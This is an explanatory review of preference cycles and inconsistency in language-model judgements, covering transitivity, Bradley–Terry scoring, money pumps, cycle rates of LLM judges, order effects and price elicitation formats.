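# Inconsistent preference judgements in language models: evidence, causes and methods for handling them

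## What does it mean for a set of preference judgements to contradict itself?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can compare almost any two things described in words. Developers use these comparisons to grade other models' answers, designers of software agents use them to estimate what a customer would pay, and some researchers use them to find out what a model itself appears to value. All of this work relies on pairwise judgements of which of two options is better and, sometimes, by how much. Each judgement may look sensible by itself, but when someone combines many of them into a ranking or a price, they can be impossible to satisfy together.

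Suppose a model compares three essays, A, B and C, on argument, evidence and style. From best to worst, it ranks them A, B, C on argument, B, C, A on evidence, and C, A, B on style. The model then takes the essays two at a time and picks whichever wins on more criteria. A beats B on argument and style, B beats C on argument and evidence, and C beats A on evidence and style. Two of the three criteria support each verdict, but no essay is best, because each loses to one of the others.

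The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in eighteenth-century work on elections, with voters instead of criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, argue that a careful individual can also have cyclic preferences, and they cite a survey in which 17 of 62 students had such preferences among three imaginary marriage candidates. Cycles can occur even under a stricter rule. If an option must win on eleven of twelve criteria to count as better, twelve options are enough to form a cycle.

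For someone who needs a winner, the order of the questions determines the result. If A is compared with C first and the winner is then compared with B, B wins. If the first comparison is A against B, the final winner is C, and if it is B against C, the final winner is A. Scoring each essay separately would avoid this, because numerical scores cannot form a cycle. But if the score is the sum of an essay's places on the three criteria, all three essays tie, and the scores support none of the three verdicts.

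### Completeness, transitivity and utility

In decision theory, a set of judgements gives a ranking only if it is complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The essay judgements are complete but not transitive, because they form a preference cycle, a chain of preferences that leads back to the option it started from.

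A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, note in their review of the theory that complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of options always have such a function. If the ranking is strict, numbering the options from least to most preferred produces one. If the preferences contain a cycle, no such function exists, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which would make A's number larger than itself. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls this an ordinal representation.

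Work on language models often uses "completeness" more loosely than textbooks do. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, restrict the model to a single token of output (a word or a piece of one) and measure completeness as the probability that this token is one of the labels on the menu. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use a model's average confidence across many comparisons as a proxy. Both studies use a forced choice, so the model cannot answer "these are equally good".

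Without a tie option, an indifferent model must still pick something. Its picks may be arbitrary, and arbitrary picks can produce cycles, which count as contradictions. Allowing ties doesn't remove every contradiction, since a judge may call A equal to B and B equal to C but still put A above C. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the classical count of contradictory triples to such cases.

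### How many cycles would pure chance produce?

Three options make three pairs, and each pair has two possible answers, so there are eight patterns in all.

| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | A, B, C |
| A | B | C | cycle |
| A | C | A | A, C, B |
| A | C | C | C, A, B |
| B | B | A | B, A, C |
| B | B | C | B, C, A |
| B | C | A | cycle |
| B | C | C | C, B, A |

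Of the eight possible patterns of preference between the pairs in a triple, six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that flips a fair coin for every pair therefore produces a cycle in 25% of triples on average. This is the baseline for any cycle rate measured on triples.

Larger sets need some care. The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith found a way to count the cyclic triples among n options from the number of wins alone. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to models that set priorities for housing and emergency care. With s wins for each option, the count is

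T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

The first term is the number of triples. The second is the number of triples in which one option beats both of the others, which happens in every ranked triple but never in a cyclic one. Each of the three essays has one win, so the second term is 0 and T is 1. In a consistent ranking, the essays would have 2, 1 and 0 wins, so the second term would be 1 and T would be 0.

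The same work gives the largest number of cyclic triples that a set can contain. This maximum is 100% of all triples for three options, 50% for five and about 28% for thirty, and it falls towards 25% as the set grows. The coin-flipper averages 25% at any size, so in a large set it is almost as contradictory as a judge can be. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the cyclic triples found to the maximum. With thirty options, the coin-flipper would score about 0.09.

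Some studies test groups of more than three options. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of five-option groups that contain no cycle. Five options make ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of judgements, of which only 120 are rankings. Random judgements would therefore contain no cycle about 12% of the time, compared with 75% for groups of three, so a score of 90% is a stronger result on groups of five.

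A low cycle rate is also weaker evidence of real preferences than it may look, because a model can avoid cycles while ignoring the options. If a model always picks whichever option comes first in the prompt, and is asked about A and B, then B and C, then A and C, its answers will form a perfect ranking. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that shuffles the candidates at random and then answers every question according to that order. Its answers never contradict each other within a run, but its ranking changes from run to run.

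### How researchers question a model

The usual method is a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues give the model two options, described as observations about the state of the world, ask which implied state it would prefer, and require a reply of only "A" or "B". They then swap the options and ask again. They repeat the question several times because a model normally picks its words with some randomness and may not answer the same way twice. An option's win rate against the other is its share of all these answers.

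For instance, suppose a researcher asks a model to compare essays A and B twenty times in each order, and the model picks A 18 times when A comes first and 8 times when A comes second. A's win rate is 26 out of 40, or 65%, so the researcher records A over B. Averaging over both orders keeps a preference for the first position from being mistaken for a preference for A. But it also hides the fact that B won 12 times out of 20 when B came first, which matters to a user who asks only once and so gets only one of the two orders.

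Chawla and colleagues control for such effects more thoroughly. They present every pair in four wordings and both orders, and they label the items at random so that a bias towards the letter A cannot matter. With 50 items there are 1,225 pairs, which makes 9,800 prompts before any repetition. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs among 144 scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues studied 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. They asked about only some of these, using a procedure that favours pairs of outcomes with similar estimated values and few comparisons so far.

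When Buchanan and Foster can inspect a model's inner workings, they obtain the choice probability without sampling, using the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible token. For closed models, they ask the same question repeatedly, as one would with people.

### From win rates to scores

Win rates call for a more graded notion of consistency than single answers do. The most common tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each option has one score and the chance that it wins a comparison depends on the difference between two scores:

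P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same rates. Because scores are single numbers, the model imposes transitivity on whatever data it receives. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives this as the reason the model cannot represent a cyclic preference.

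Single answers drawn from a Bradley–Terry judge can still form cycles. With the scores above, asking each of the three questions once will produce a cycle about 13% of the time, because the weaker option sometimes wins. So a cycle in one round of answers does not show that the judge lacks an underlying order. Showing that requires looking at how often each option wins over repeated rounds.

The condition that researchers test on rates is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is more demanding and predicts 90%, because under it the odds multiply. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the majorities still give the order A, B, C, but the rate is 20 points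 too low to meet the condition. At 40%, the majorities would also form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues give an example of the more serious kind. They gave GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it also strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

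A failure of strong stochastic transitivity does not by itself rule out a single order. The condition holds if every option has the same amount of random noise, but Mazeika and colleagues fit a model they call Thurstonian, in which each option's value follows a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.3. Then A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. The means put the options in a clear order, but the condition fails because it requires A to beat C at least 99% of the time. A cycle in the true majority rates is stronger evidence against a single order, since neither model can produce one.

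### Order and amount

Many applications require judgements of how much better one option is than another, not just which is better, and these judgements can also contradict one another. Suppose a model compares three hotel rooms for a traveller. It judges room B worth $40 more than room A, and room C worth $30 more than room B, which implies that C is worth $70 more than A. But when asked to compare A and C directly, it judges C worth $100 more.

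The answers give a consistent order, with C above B and B above A, but the amounts are inconsistent. Adding the difference between A and B to the difference between B and C makes room C worth $70 more than A, whereas the direct comparison of A and C gives a figure that is off by $30. The judgements therefore have ordinal consistency, which concerns the order of the options, but lack cardinal consistency, which also requires the stated sizes of the differences to add up.

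Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, prove that stated differences fit one utility function exactly when they sum to zero around every closed loop. In the example, the differences are +$40 from A to B, +$30 from B to C, and −$100 from C back to A, which sum to −$30. If every loop sums to zero, one can set any option's value to zero and find the value of each other option by adding the differences along any path to it, because all paths give the same total. If some loop does not sum to zero, the value of an option depends on the path.

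The best compromise between the three answers, meaning the values with the smallest sum of squared errors, is $0 for A, $50 for B and $90 for C. These values put B $50 above A, C $40 above B and C $90 above A, so each of the three stated amounts is off by $10. Ford and colleagues report this kind of leftover error for real models. They compute it from averages over repeated calls, since any single dollar answer may be high or low by chance.

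Cardinal consistency implies ordinal consistency, but the reverse does not hold, so a judge can pass every test for cycles and still give amounts that no set of values could reproduce. In practice, Buchanan and Foster found that models choosing between investments kept a fairly stable order, while the strength of their preferences shifted with the presentation of the menu. Dollar amounts, unlike bare choices, also require the assumption that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price. This leaves out tight budgets and the possibility that a dollar matters more to a traveller who has already spent a good deal.

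### The money pump

The classical argument that cycles are a defect is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts because of its own preferences but that leaves it with what it started with and less money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and holds A. A dealer offers it C in exchange for A and one dollar, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. For the same reason, it then pays a dollar to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It holds A again but is three dollars poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the 1955 version that introduced the idea, in which a professor pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts and ends up with the contract he started with.

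The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two assumptions behind the money-pump argument. The agent must be able to hold the options together with money, and for every swap it prefers, there must always be some sum, however small, that it would pay, regardless of what it has already spent. Gustafsson points out that the simple version also needs an agent that treats each offer as if it were the only one. How far money pumps threaten real systems is a separate question. Buchanan and Foster are concerned that the money would belong to the person who has handed a decision over to the model.

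An agent can lose money this way even if its order has no cycle. Suppose an agent starts with room A and trades according to the hotel-room amounts. It would pay up to $100 to exchange A for C, then accept $30 to exchange C for B and $40 to exchange B for A. It would then have room A again, having paid $100 and received $70. At exactly these prices, the agent is indifferent to every trade. If the dealer improves each price by a dollar in the agent's favor, the agent strictly prefers to make all three trades, and the dealer still keeps $27.

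### What is the judgement about?

The definitions above apply to any set of answers, but the meaning of a contradiction depends on what the answers are supposed to report. Three cases are easy to confuse because their prompts and measures look alike.

Often the judgement concerns the quality of a text. A model that grades or compares texts, usually the answers of other models, is called an LLM judge. Liu and colleagues, for example, had models compare summaries for coherence. Such judgements can be right or wrong, at least roughly, by a standard outside the model, and human ratings can serve as a check. Where a correct order exists, a cycle proves at least one error. Chawla and colleagues include two tasks with a correct order, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Essays are less clear, because the three criteria in the opening example may have no correct weighting.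 In that case, every verdict can be defensible even though the set contradicts itself.

A model may instead be asked to judge the preferences of a person described in the prompt. Ford and colleagues gave models short statements, such as one from a flyer who mainly wants a low fare and will accept a less convenient flight, and asked what this person would pay. If the person's preferences fit a utility function, contradictory answers mean that the model has misjudged the person somewhere, though we can't tell from the contradiction which answer is wrong. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since the model could attribute to the flyer a coherent set of values that the flyer would reject.

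Finally, the judgement may be about the model's own values. Mazeika and colleagues ask models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The prompts describe no person and give no standard of quality, so the answers cannot be checked against anything outside the model. Their consistency is therefore a large part of the evidence that the model has any values to measure. Chawla and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that a model behaves as if it had preference orderings. The boundary with the previous case is not sharp. When a user asks a model to pick an investment and does not mention risk, the model is acting for the user, but its own default attitude to risk determines the choice.

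## How often do language models that grade text produce preference cycles?

In most measurements since 2025, LLM judges produced preference cycles in fewer than 5% of triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. One study reports 12% and 15% for two judges, but these may be percentages of a smaller set of triples. The rates are higher when researchers also count contradictions involving ties, most of which arise because the judge changes its verdict when the two texts swap places. Pokharel and colleagues summarize the literature as showing that cycles are common, vary between models and tasks, and are worse for weaker judges. That seems directionally right, but each rate depends heavily on how the researchers measured it.

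### Chatbots measured against one opponent

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) examines AlpacaEval, an automated test in which chatbots answer 805 instructions. A judge compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo, and the chatbots' win rates against it determine their ranking. This method requires few comparisons because a new chatbot needs only one opponent. But it assumes that whichever of two chatbots does better against the baseline would also win a direct comparison between them, and preference cycles would break that assumption.

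Xu and colleagues had two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare existing answers from 20 chatbots. Both judges date from 2023 and are several generations old, so their cycle rates are weak evidence about current models. The study recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer's label, not just which answer it chose. It averaged this probability over both orders of presentation, with two calls per order, and treated any average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

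Their simpler measure is the percentage of non-transitive cases (PNT). For three chatbots A, B and C,

PNT = instructions with a contradictory set of verdicts / all instructions.

If ties are allowed, comparing three texts in pairs can produce 27 patterns of verdicts. Thirteen are consistent and 14 are contradictory, but only two of the 14 are cycles. The other 12 include at least one tie, as when A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C.

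PNT ignores how bad a contradiction is. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.8 against B, and B 0.8 against C. Each of these is odds of 4 to 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model A should beat C at 16 to 1, or 0.94. If the judge gives A 0.05 against C, PNT records one violation, and it records the same at 0.45. At 0.60 it records nothing, although 0.60 is still far from 0.94. Xu and colleagues therefore add the soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD), which they compute for each instruction and average:

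SNTD = ⅓ [D(p_AB, q_AB) + D(p_BC, q_BC) + D(p_AC, q_AC)].

Here p is the judge's probability for a pair, and q is the probability that the other two pairs imply. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they agree. For A against C, the implied probability is

q_AC = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_AB + s_BC)), with s = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where s is the difference in Bradley–Terry scores that would produce p.

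The table gives PNT for four triples of chatbots, first with the tie band and then without it.

| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best one well ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Best two close, third well behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
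| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the contradiction rate (PNT) is about twice as high for three chatbots of similar quality as for three that differ widely. SNTD is also higher, at 0.143 compared with 0.112. Across all triples of the 20 chatbots, both measures peak where the gaps in quality are smallest. GPT-3.5-Turbo shows no such pattern, with PNT above 20% throughout and SNTD at about 0.26. Xu and colleagues attribute this to an inability to tell the answers apart.

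The finding that the weaker judge contradicts itself more depends partly on how ties are counted. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chooses by position, so averaging the two orders leaves many of its probabilities near 0.5, and the tie band turns these into ties. In the columns without ties, its PNT falls to 2% or less, which is lower than GPT-4-Turbo's in two of the four triples. GPT-3.5-Turbo still does much worse on SNTD, which uses no tie band.

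To measure the effect on a leaderboard, Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the chatbots held the same place in all 20, though an average of 61% kept their place between any two rankings. The overall win rates contained no cycle, but they did not fit a single scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but its actual rate was 0.72.

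These shifts need not all come from contradictory judgements. A judge could rank the answers to each instruction without contradiction and still produce a different leaderboard for each baseline, because different instructions favour different chatbots, much as the three criteria favoured different essays. Sampling error can also swap the ranks of chatbots with similar win rates, since with 805 instructions a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. Whatever the cause, a leaderboard with one baseline depends partly on the choice of baseline.

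As a remedy, Xu and colleagues had the judge compare every pair of chatbots and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into scores. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by human votes. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 96.4%, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval, and the Kendall correlation was 86.3%, compared with 82.1%. Twenty chatbots form 190 pairs, so the tournament put 13 pairs in the opposite order to the human ranking, compared with 17 for AlpacaEval. Without the length correction, the tournament reversed 30 pairs and AlpacaEval 35. The improvement is small, and some of it may come from using many more comparisons. A tournament with fewer comparisons, which would match a newcomer to a field of 20 with about five well-chosen opponents, did almost as well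 as the full one.

### Rare cycles can affect most documents

A judge can produce cycles in a small share of triples and still produce at least one cycle in most documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used 30 documents from SummEval, a collection of news articles with machine-written summaries and human ratings. Each document had summaries from eight systems. Four judges (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1) compared every pair of a document's summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They answered each question three times and could not declare a tie.

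Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles, but between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle. The share of documents is higher because each document's eight summaries make 56 triples, any of which can be a cycle. Llama had the lowest rate, 0.8% on coherence, or about 0.45 cycles per document. If cycles occurred independently across triples, 36% of documents would have at least one (1 − 0.992^56), close to the actual share of 33%. With a judge choosing at random, only about one document in 6,700 would have no cycles.

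If cyclic triples occurred independently at Mistral's 4.1% rate on coherence, about 90% of documents would contain at least one. Only 50% did, so the cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. Some clustering is unavoidable. If a model's verdicts form a perfect ranking except that the fifth summary beats the first, this one reversal creates three cycles, one with each summary in between. But one document alone had 17 cyclic triples. The maximum for eight summaries is 20 and random verdicts would average 14, so Mistral's verdicts on that document were no more consistent than coin flips.

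Gupta and Kumar recommend that evaluators report the share of documents with a cycle and the spread across documents, not only the average. This makes sense when someone will act on each document separately, for example by publishing the winning summary. The average is more relevant for ranking the eight systems over all documents. Grading for fluency tended to produce cycles in the most documents, and fluency also did badly in their other diagnostic, which gives each summary a set of plausible scores instead of one.

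Gupta and Kumar also tested a repair, which searches for the ranking that reverses the fewest of the judge's verdicts. Compared with ranking the eight systems on coherence by number of wins, the repair brought Llama's ranking closer to the human ranking by one pair out of 28, moved GPT-4o mini's one pair further away, and changed nothing for the other two judges. They conclude that the cycles are sparse noise and leave little to repair. That is plausible, but such small changes in four rankings of eight systems are weak evidence either way.

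The same comparison shows that a model can produce few cycles and still rank texts inaccurately. About 96% of Mistral's triples on coherence contained no cycle, but its ranking had a Kendall correlation of only 0.07 with the human one, which is close to no relation.

### Cycles in judgements of long answers

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions and tested three language models as judges on a sample. It had each judge make every comparison three times and took the majority answer. GPT-4o produced cycles at a rate of 4.7%, Llama 4 Scout at 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 15.3%.

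The cycle rates reported by Jahan and colleagues depend on which triples they count. They put some triples in a separate category, "not testable". Their example is a judge that prefers B to both A and C, after which no verdict on A and C could complete a cycle. The same is true if B loses both comparisons. If the published rates leave out all such triples, a judge choosing at random would have a cycle rate of 50% instead of 25%. Gemini's 15.3% would then correspond to only about 6% of all triples, because every cycle is testable but a consistent triple is testable only when B ranks in the middle. That happens one time in three if the labels are arbitrary.

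The three judges were almost equally accurate, although Gemini's cycle rate was more than three times GPT-4o's. GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 69% of the time, and Gemini and Llama did so 68% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers lowered Gemini's and Llama's accuracy by about two percentage points but barely changed GPT-4o's. This is consistent with order effects contributing to cycles, but three judges are too few to establish that.

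### The order of presentation

A judge's leaning towards the first or second text can create cycles, hide them or turn them into ties, depending on how researchers ask. Take three texts so similar that the judge simply picks the one shown first:

- If the prompts show A before B and B before C, showing A before C last produces a ranking, while showing C before A produces a cycle.
- If the order is random, the answers amount to coin flips, and a quarter of such triples will be cycles.
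- If researchers ask in both orders and record a changed verdict as a tie, all three pairs tie and no contradiction remains.

Suppose that, under the last method, A and C differ just enough for the judge to choose A in both orders, but the other two pairs are too close for it to choose consistently. The results then show A as equal to B, B as equal to C, and A as better than C. Many studies count this as a contradiction, although a judge that cannot detect small differences would naturally produce it.

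Gupta and Kumar made 40,320 calls, which is exactly enough to compare 28 pairs three times for each combination of 30 documents, four criteria and four judges. They had no calls left to ask about each pair in both orders, so their cycle counts include any effect of order. Xu and colleagues did ask in both orders. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the three close chatbots, at least one verdict depended on order for 588 of the 805 instructions, and the verdicts were contradictory for 67 of those 588. They were contradictory for only one of the other 217 instructions.

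Xu and colleagues argue that position is not the only cause of cycles and that the judge's own criteria can also be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. For this triple, the evidence for circular criteria comes from a single instruction. They also found that averaging over both orders, rather than choosing one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44% but slightly increased those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose position-driven answers became ties.

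*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a larger test and newer judges. The test used 650 questions with six answers each, and 13 models compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed. It had an easy version, in which the six answers came from models of very different strength, and a hard version, in which all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hard version resembles choosing among several drafts by one model.

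They report the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order, and the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking with ties. If a judge prefers A in one order and B in the other, no ranking can fit both verdicts, so every order-dependent pair requires at least one change. Multiplying the share of such pairs by 15, the total number of pairs, gives the number of changes that order effects alone require.

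| Judge | Answers | Changes forced by order effects | Changes needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | easy | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | hard | 3.75 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | easy | 2.15 | 2.16 |
| GPT-5-Chat | hard | 6.54 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | easy | 3.32 | 3.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | hard | 8.60 | 8.87 |
| People | easy | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| People | hard | 4.98 | 6.52 |

Once order effects are accounted for, almost no contradictions remain. Even on the hard answers, fitting Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts to a consistent ranking means changing only a third of a verdict more per question than order effects already require. This remainder is a lower bound, because each order-dependent pair can be ranked in whichever direction requires the fewest changes, which can hide some cycles. Still, the measure of coherence across the whole set is mostly a second measure of order effects.

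The order effects are large. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 judges, changed its verdict on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 14% and 44%. The figures for people come from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of a pair to different students, so these figures mix disagreement between people with inconsistency within one person, and a single careful grader might be more consistent.

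### Do contradictions on close pairs matter?

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano and small open models from the Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 families. The judges compared 200 school reading texts for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality. They saw each pair in both orders, and if the verdict changed, it was recorded as a tie. All six judges had a strict cycle rate of 0.0% on both collections. Contradictions involving ties were common, with two ties and one preference occurring in 3.6% to 29.3% of triples. The share of contradictory triples had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of verdicts that depended on order.

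Brocai and Becker argue that such contradictions do little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge is expected to give inconsistent verdicts on two texts of nearly equal quality. Putting two neighbouring texts in the wrong order barely changes a ranking of 200, and does much less harm than a mistake about two texts that are far apart. Gemma 3 4B changed 78% of its verdicts on the reading texts when the two texts in a pair were swapped, and GPT-5.4 nano changed 22%, yet their rankings had similar correlations with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69).

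Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on far-apart pairs correlated strongly (0.90) with agreement with the human ranking. The share of contradictory triples had a correlation of −0.61 with that agreement, which was not statistically significant. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that 12 data points could easily miss a moderate effect, so this does not show that contradictions are irrelevant. Their argument also applies best to collections that vary widely in quality. A developer choosing the best of six drafts by one model compares almost only close pairs, where an unstable verdict can decide the winner.

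Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, also found that preferences were unstable only in close calls. They tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. JEV compared all pairs among 80 survey answers about interest rates. Of the 82,160 triples, 639 (0.8%) were cycles, which gives a coefficient of consistency of 0.97. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in about 20% of the cases they checked, so the direction of JEV's preferences was much more reliable than their strength.

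In the wider study of more than 27,000 pairs, swapping the order changed JEV's winner 8.8% of the time. The rate was 37% in the group where JEV was least confident, and zero among the 12,103 pairs where it gave its choice a probability above 0.95. If other judges behave like this, a user could find most of the doubtful verdicts from the stated probabilities, without having each pair judged in both orders. GPT-5.4 mini and nano are the newest general-purpose judges in any of these counts, and both are small models, so the rates for the largest models of 2026 remain unknown.

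### Why rates from different studies do not line up

Published rates for GPT-4o alone range from under 5% to 24%. The higher figure comes from *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which counts the model's judgements of a set of answers as contradictory if they contain at least one violation of transitivity, including violations that involve ties. GPT-4o's judgements were contradictory for 11.7% of sets of four answers and 24.3% of sets of five.

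The jump from 11.7% to 24.3% is mostly because larger sets contain more triples. A set of four contains four triples, and a set of five contains ten. If each triple failed independently 3.1% of the time, 11.7% of the sets of four would contain a failure, and so would about 27% of the sets of five. This estimate is rough because triples that share pairs are not independent, but it suggests that the same behaviour could appear as 3%, 12% or 24%, depending only on whether the unit is a triple, a set of four or a set of five.

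| Study | Judge | What counts | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | cycles and ties | instructions, per triple of chatbots | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | cycles only | instructions, per triple of chatbots | 0.25–2.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar | four judges | cycles only | triples | 0.8–4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar | four judges | cycles only | documents with 56 triples | 33–67% |
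| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | cycles only | triples, perhaps only testable ones | 4.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | cycles and ties | sets of four answers | 11.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | cycles and ties | sets of five answers | 24.3% |
| Brocai and Becker | GPT-5.4 mini | cycles and ties | triples | 9.9–13.8% |
| Brocai and Becker | GPT-5.4 mini | cycles only | triples | 0.0% |
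| Denney and DiGiuseppe | JEV | cycles only | triples | 0.8% |

The treatment of ties can matter as much as the unit. Wang and colleagues at first recorded a tie whenever the two orders of the answers gave different outcomes. They then added the judge's probability for each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders and took the outcome with the largest total. With the same model and answers, this change cut GPT-4o's rate on sets of four from 11.7% to 2.8%.

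The rate of contradictions also depends on the texts being compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro's order effects more than tripled between Feng and colleagues' easy and hard answers, so closely matched texts will produce more contradictions than varied ones, even with the same judge and prompt.

The number of calls also affects how often cycles appear, because averaging repeated answers reduces noise. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the overall win rates of their 20 chatbots when they used four calls for each comparison. When they randomly kept only one of the four, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen. Over 50 such draws, the soft deviation in the win rates was on average about a third higher than with all four calls.

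## Does a model state the same preference when the question is put in another form?

The judges in the previous section chose the better of two texts. A developer could instead ask for a score, a price, or the payment that would make two options equally attractive. These different ways of asking for a preference are called elicitation formats. If a model's answers all reflect one underlying preference, they should agree across formats.

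Models often state a different preference when the question is put in another form. When models put prices on flights, apartments and hotel rooms, changing the format usually changed the amounts, but it clearly reversed the preferred offer in at most one comparison in eight. When models both chose between gambles and priced them, the two formats gave different answers about which gamble was better 31% to 48% of the time.

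### Prices for single items and for pairs of offers

Ford and colleagues had models estimate what a described user would pay and tested whether the answers depended on the question's format. Their item query describes one item without a listed price and asks for the most the user would pay. Their offer-pair query describes two items with listed prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. A positive answer means the second price would have to rise, so the user prefers the second offer, and a negative answer means the user prefers the first.

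Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay at most $300 for a slow flight and $400 for a fast one. The slow flight costs $220 and the fast one $360. The traveller would gain $80 from buying the slow flight and $40 from buying the fast one, so the slow flight is better by $40. If someone asks the model about the pair directly, with the fast flight second, it should answer −$40. For an offer of item x at price p and an offer of item y at price q, the answer should be

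(U(y) − q) − (U(x) − p),

where U is the value of an item in dollars.

Ford and colleagues test the hypothesis that one set of dollar values reproduces the average answer to every question in both formats. They let each item take any value and assume nothing about how travel time or floor space affects that value, so a wrong formula for what makes a flight or an apartment attractive can't cause a rejection.

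Their global test measures the error left over by the best-fitting values:

misfit = √(average of (average answer − answer implied by the values)²).

Even if the model's preferences were consistent, random variation in its answers would leave some misfit. To estimate how much, the researchers generated 2,000 artificial data sets in which the best-fitting values were exactly right and the answers varied as much as the model's real ones. They rejected the hypothesis of consistency only if almost none of the artificial data sets had a misfit as large as that of the real data.

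Two local tests show where the answers disagree. The path test compares the direct answer about two offers with the sum of the answers that link them through a third offer, as in the hotel example where $40 and $30 did not add up to $100. The format test subtracts what each offer costs from its item price, then compares the difference between the two results with the answer about the pair.

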